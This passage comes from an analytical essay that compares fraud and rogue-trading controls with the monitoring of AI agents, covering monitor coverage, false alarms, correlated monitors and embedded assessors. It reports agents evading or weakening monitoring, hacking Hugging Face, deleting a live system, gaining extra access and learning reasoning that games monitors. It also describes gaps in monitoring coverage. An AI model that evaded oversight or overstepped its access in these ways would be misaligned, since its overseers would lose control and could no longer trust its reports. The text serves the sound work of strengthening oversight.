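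Other organizations are missing from these cases because nobody discovered what went wrong in them. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated how many there are from the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had audited the energy company Enron and about a fifth of large American listed companies. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists, investors and the clients' own staff examined them with great suspicion.

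The economists compared how often misconduct from before the scandal came to light at Andersen's former clients and at other companies. Suppose the rates were 3 percent and 1 percent. If both groups were equally dishonest, ordinary scrutiny found at most a third of the misconduct. It may have found less, because even very suspicious people overlook things.

"How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?" gives a best estimate that about a third of corporate fraud was detected, with a plausible range of 24 to 45 percent. So at least half of the fraud, and probably two thirds or more, went undetected. The paper also estimates that in an average year about 10 percent of large American public companies commit securities fraud, which mostly means misleading investors.

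The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were no more prone to fraud than other companies. The economists compared the two groups in the years before the scandal and found no sign of a difference that would undermine this assumption. The estimate also relies on allegations, most of which companies settled without a court deciding whether anyone had intended to deceive. Senior managers often know about this kind of fraud because they are the ones misleading investors, so the figure can't be applied directly to processes that managers don't know about. The estimate does show that a list of discovered cases may leave out more than it includes.

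The experiments avoid much of this problem. Evans and colleagues included 50 normal scans, so they could count false alarms as well as failures. Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at both clean and dirty factories, which let them count honest reports along with the failures.

A few of the case histories also include a comparison group, such as the Barings traders who could not settle their own trades, or the two banks that the Wells Fargo investigator held up as examples in 2004. These comparisons show what happened to similar people under different rules, so they are better evidence about causes than a striking email from the week before a collapse. However, neither is a controlled experiment, and the second relies on one internal report.

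## Which of these failures carry over to monitoring AI agents

All three failures can occur when a company monitors AI agents, because people still choose what to monitor, judge the alerts and decide what to stop. The biggest change is scale. Société Générale had to notice one trader among the 143 in his division, while a large AI company may have to find ten harmful runs among a million every day. Some old remedies, such as making traders take holidays, are much less useful when the worker is software.

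### Comparisons with human insiders

In an essay republished by O'Reilly, McCallum compares AI agents with rogue traders such as Leeson. McCallum expects companies to give agents too much freedom and too little supervision, so a problem could grow for a long time before anyone finds it. For example, an agent might record sales that never happened, and nobody would know until an investor or someone reviewing the budget checked the records against reality. McCallum calls this "Rogue Operator Threat" and thinks it may put more money at risk than rogue trading, because many more kinds of company will use agents.

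An AI agent that invents sales resembles Leeson more in his control of the records than in his betting. Leeson raised his bets to win back his losses, but the agent has no losses to win back, so its errors may add up steadily instead of doubling. They could still grow faster if the company used the false sales to set the next target, as Wells Fargo did.

*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) starts from personnel security, the work of protecting an organization from its own staff. Martin once headed the British government's center for protective security, and Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. They define an insider as a person who "betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways" and argue that the definition also applies to an AI system.

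Most known human insiders turned harmful after they were hired, too late for vetting to catch them. An agent can also change after a company has tested it, for instance because well-meaning developers keep editing its instructions. Employees also tend to accumulate access rights, since nobody cancels the old ones when they change roles. Leeson, for example, kept control of settlement after Barings let him trade with its own money. An agent could similarly gain access by telling a manager that it needs it to finish a task.

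In RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, Martin and Mercer predicted that AI insiders would be harder to find than human ones, because they can take in more information and spot patterns in it better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face don't fit this prediction well, because they wrote openly about what they were doing.

Neither comparison tests whether any control works on agents. Martin and Mercer also admit that many personnel security practices have little evidence behind them even for humans.

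### Does an agent need a motive?

One objection is that these comparisons assume motives that agents may not have. Leeson wanted to hide his losses and keep his job, but an agent has no job to lose, and when it writes something false it may only be producing an answer that sounds likely. Martin and Mercer accept much of this. They call benign intentions "less clear-cut" in an AI system, warn against ascribing human traits to machines, and deny that a misleading answer shows an intent to deceive. They reply that humans and AI systems can behave in similar ways for very different reasons, and that similar defenses may therefore work on both.

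This reply is convincing for controls that check actions. Comparing two records will reveal a wrong price whether a trader falsified it or a program miscalculated it. Nobody intended the errors at Knight Capital or the Vancouver exchange. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. The agent decided that the most efficient solution was to delete the live system and rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage. The paper classifies this as a case of an agent working as designed. A rule that stopped agents from deleting live systems would have prevented the outage without anyone needing to know what the agent wanted.

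The reply is much weaker for controls that work through fear or loyalty. A bank can threaten its traders with prison, but Martin and Mercer have no obvious way to deter an AI agent itself, so their version of deterrence is aimed at the people who might manipulate it.

Motives also matter because an agent pursuing a goal may look for a way around a new monitor, while a program with an accidental fault won't react to one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on internal models and private information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), METR concluded that agents at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorized operations, but were still too clumsy to do much damage. Two months after METR published the report, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

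METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It now wants outside researchers to investigate the worst ones to find out whether training reinforced the behavior. Researchers can study an agent's motives by changing what it knows or stands to gain and seeing whether it acts differently, as Anthropic did when it replayed the Mythos 5 run.

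### More records than anyone can read

Agents leave much fuller records than traders do. Société Générale's inspectors had to piece together Kerviel's actions from emails and trading data, while an agent's transcript usually includes its reasoning as well. Attention failures would be easy to prevent if people could read every transcript, but analyzing transcripts is expensive, even with AI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent about $400,000 on AI analysis. That is about $300 for each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, though the total also included analysis of the message board. At $300 each, analyzing a million transcripts a day would cost a company $300 million a day.

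Companies therefore use cheap monitors for most activity and save the stronger ones for work they consider risky. An assessor from METR found in March 2026 that Anthropic's monitoring missed entire categories of its agents' activity. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI reported leaving less than 0.1 percent of traffic unmonitored, yet its monitors did not cover the hacking tests that led to the attack. Even if the figure had applied to all activity, 0.1 percent of a million runs is 1,000, which is close to the number of agents that used the July message board (about 1,200). A company that reports its monitoring coverage should also say what the unmonitored agents were doing.

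Better coverage can also produce more false alarms. Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs a day, ten of them harmful. A monitor that examines every run, catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest would flag about 1,000 harmless runs a day along with the nine harmful ones.

- Real alerts: 9
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alerts that are real: 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9 percent
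- Review time at ten minutes each: 10,090 minutes, or about 168 hours

Reading the alerts would take 21 people an eight-hour day. If each person works five days a week and the agents run every day, the company would need about 30. At an assumed $150,000 each, they would cost $4.5 million a year, which a large AI company can afford.

These reviewers would be harder to keep alert, because they would see about 111 false alarms for every real one. In the breast-scan experiment, radiologists missed 30 percent of cancers that were about as rare. Reviewers who missed the same share of real alerts would find about six of the ten harmful runs each day.

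Cutting false alarms helps more than hiring more people to review alerts. If the monitor wrongly flagged only 0.01 percent of harmless runs, the company would get about 109 alerts a day, which three people could read. But a monitor with a higher threshold for raising an alert will usually miss more harmful runs too.

Staff can also group the alerts, which was nobody's job at Société Générale. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents used the same message board, so alerts about them would have had that board in common.

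The example also assumes that the company knows its monitor catches nine in ten harmful runs. In practice, the company sees only the harmful runs the monitor catches. It can estimate the share it catches by planting test runs, as airports do with fake weapons, but only for the kinds of harm its testers thought of.

### When one copy checks another

According to Jotautaitė (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, AI companies now oversee their internal agents mainly with monitors built on their own models. This weakens segregation of duties. A bank has a second clerk check a trade partly because two people seldom make the same mistake. Two copies of one model had the same training, so both may well accept the same excuse.

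Suppose a company's AI agents produce ten harmful runs a day, or 3,650 a year. The company uses two monitors, each of which misses 10 percent of these runs, and reviews everything that either one flags. If the monitors' mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1 percent of the harmful runs, or about 37 a year. If they always miss the same runs, both will miss 365, and the second monitor adds nothing. The company can estimate the overlap by testing both monitors on the same known harmful runs and counting how many both miss.

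*OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI weakened safety monitoring during ordinary engineering work, and that in one case an agent and its helper misread an instruction in the same way.

Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check each other's work. This should reduce shared mistakes but probably won't eliminate them, because AI companies train their models on much of the same public text. Using another vendor's model could also mean sending confidential transcripts to a competitor. A simpler program, such as Alibaba's firewall, may be a better second check because an agent's excuses can't influence it.

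### Rewards without bonuses

Training that rewards a shortcut can affect an agent much as a bonus affects an employee, even though the agent doesn't earn a bonus, fear dismissal or feel shame. The habit can also spread faster than it would among people. At Wells Fargo, employees carried their methods from branch to branch over many years, whereas a new model's habits are present from the first day everywhere the company uses it.

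Monitoring during training can catch many such shortcuts. Anthropic's training monitor reliably caught about 90 percent of the known examples it was tested on, according to Charnock and colleagues. But if a model uses 100 shortcuts and the company penalizes only the 90 its monitor recognizes, the other 10 still earn rewards, so training pushes the model toward them. The company would see detected cheating fall sharply and might think it had solved the problem. Anthropic says it does not train its models against this monitor, which makes this outcome less likely there.

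Training can also make an agent's written reasoning less useful to monitors. In METR's tests, letting monitors read an agent's reasoning raised the average share of bad behavior they caught from 52 to 80 percent. But because of a technical error, Anthropic had based rewards partly on a model's written reasoning in 8 percent of training episodes. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that scores well, even if it less accurately reflects what the model will do.

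The staff who run the agents still have incentives to overlook problems. Stopping a test delays their results, and a manager may be as reluctant to question a productive agent as Barings was to question Leeson. Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 experts, found that oversight weakens as agents prove useful. People check the work less critically, lose track of what the agents have done and gradually hand over decisions they meant to keep. This resembles the normalization of deviance, though the interviews don't show how quickly it happens. No published record shows an AI company's staff ignoring an alert to meet a deadline, but companies have published few of the messages that would reveal it.

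McCallum suggests clearing an agent's memory from time to time or replacing the agent with a new one, which is roughly equivalent to forced leave. However, a fresh copy of the same model would probably make similar choices, just as agents at OpenAI soon replaced the message board that the company had erased. Replacing the agent would be more like forced leave if a different model took over and had to get its records from the bank, as Crundwell's colleague did in Dixon.

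### Warnings that lose their meaning

Reporting failures carry over to AI agents with the least change, because a person usually makes the final decision. On June 27, OpenAI's responders traced an alert to its cause but still advised that the test could continue.

AI companies may also add steps between an event and the person who decides what to do about it. One model flags a transcript, a filter removes flags that look unimportant, another model summarizes the rest, and a person reads the summary. The filter may discard a real case, or the summary may make it sound dull, much as the engineers' doubts about Challenger were lost before they reached the people at the top. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic has not extensively tested the summarizing and human-review stages of its monitoring. Anthropic has also sometimes changed its filters without measuring whether the changes cause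 them to discard more real cases. The company could test the whole chain by planting a harmful transcript at the start and asking the person at the end what happened.

Agents rarely give tips, although they have less reason than employees to fear retaliation because they have no careers to lose. Some agents on OpenAI's message board considered warning a human but saw no easy way to reach one. A company can fix that by giving agents a command for reporting problems, but the command would need its own reviewers. If one run in a thousand sent a needless warning, a million runs a day would add 1,000 messages to review each day.

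### Adapting the old controls

Agents should not be able to alter the record of their own actions, just as traders should not keep the books. The system that carries out an agent's commands can keep a separate log on a machine that the agent can't write to. The best evidence for such logs comes from Alibaba's firewall. The log must also be complete. Charnock and colleagues report that about 10 percent of the agents' activity in the Hugging Face case was missing from the transcripts because of restarts and runs that ended early. Separate logs require storage and engineering time, and staff must protect any private data in them. None of the cases includes a figure for what this would cost.

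Limits work better if a separate system enforces them. Knight Capital had a $2 million limit but had not connected it to the router. McCallum suggests requiring human approval once an agent places more than ten orders an hour. Google has described a program that checks each action an agent proposes against fixed rules, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user to confirm it. A company also needs a limit on the total for all its agents. If 1,000 agents may each spend $100 an hour, together they can spend $2.4 million a day without any of them exceeding its own limit.

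The main drawback of limits is that they interrupt work. If those 1,000 agents each asked for approval once an hour, and each request took a minute to check, the company would need 17 people approving requests at all times. Those people would probably soon start approving requests without thinking. A limit that ordinary work rarely reaches would avoid this. Knight's losses and the Amazon outage suggest that automatic limits could prevent a lot of harm, but no published experiment has compared companies with and without them.

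Reconciliation needs little change when agents handle money. Staff can compare an agent's payments with the bank's statement and its sales with what customers say they bought. They can also compare the cloud provider's bill with a list of the runs they approved. Bollinger and colleagues suggest that unusual bills could be a sign that an agent is operating beyond its limits, and note that cloud providers can see traffic that the people monitoring AI safety cannot.

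The best available evidence for reconciliation comes from the ACFE survey, where it exposed frauds sooner than tips did, but people, not AI agents, committed those frauds. Comparing records with another company takes staff time and may mean admitting fault early. Waiting also has risks, since Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, The Decoder reports. Reconciliation works less well when an agent's action creates no bill or payment, as with Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police.

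Someone also needs the authority to stop the work, and everyone else needs to know who that person is. Knight's staff had no procedure for disconnecting the router. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes. In the example of a million runs, pausing every flagged run would interrupt about 1,000 harmless ones a day, or 0.1 percent. That causes little disruption if each run is a short task. But a false alarm during a large training run could leave thousands of processors idle, so staff will be under the most pressure to continue when the work is most expensive. A person with the authority to stop the work may also decide not to use it, as Jamie Dimon did in January 2012 when he raised the limit on JPMorgan's trades instead of stopping them.

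### Assessors inside the companies

An embedded assessor is an outsider who works inside a company with nearly the same access to its systems, staff and documents as an employee. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors already work this way. Outside testers of AI have mostly examined finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Tests before release also can't show whether a company's monitors cover all its agents or how its staff respond to a warning.

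METR carried out the first embedded assessment of an AI company in March 2026. One METR employee spent only three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several weaknesses unknown to the company, including gaps in coverage. Citing METR, Charnock and colleagues describe one of these weaknesses as practically invisible to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. The assessment is the most direct evidence that assessors can find what staff have missed.

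In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised assessors continuing access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised something similar. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started. The team has six people, with company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

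OpenAI's assessors have narrower tasks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for behavior such as deception. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models might secretly work against their developers and check whether OpenAI would notice.

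Critics say this falls short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees. None can read the staff's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

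These restrictions matter because an assessor who could read transcripts but not staff messages might have found the agents' message board in June without learning that a team at OpenAI had already seen it in May.

Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't request removals simply because a finding is unfavorable.

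METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first major result of its work inside the company, shows how much such rules can hide. The report examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep information from competitors. METR could state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the missing evidence mattered, but readers can check only part of the reasoning behind those conclusions.

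METR's work on one topic at one company took the equivalent of two and a half people working full time for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models for the work.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Declining payment addresses only part of this criticism, because Anthropic still chooses its assessors. The Gujarat trial made auditors more truthful partly by taking that choice away from the factories. The assessors can still be useful, since METR's employee found real weaknesses despite those social ties.

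Government authority would not solve everything either. Wells Fargo's regulator had legal powers, but its examiners still accepted Tolstedt's explanation. Good recommendations also achieve little if nobody follows them up, as happened at Barings.

To prevent this, Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months, listing the recommendations that the company has not yet addressed. A senior employee would be formally accountable for the response, and serious unresolved problems would go to the board. If Barings' auditors had published such a report three months after their August 1994 warning, it would have shown that Leeson still had all four of the duties they wanted him to give up.
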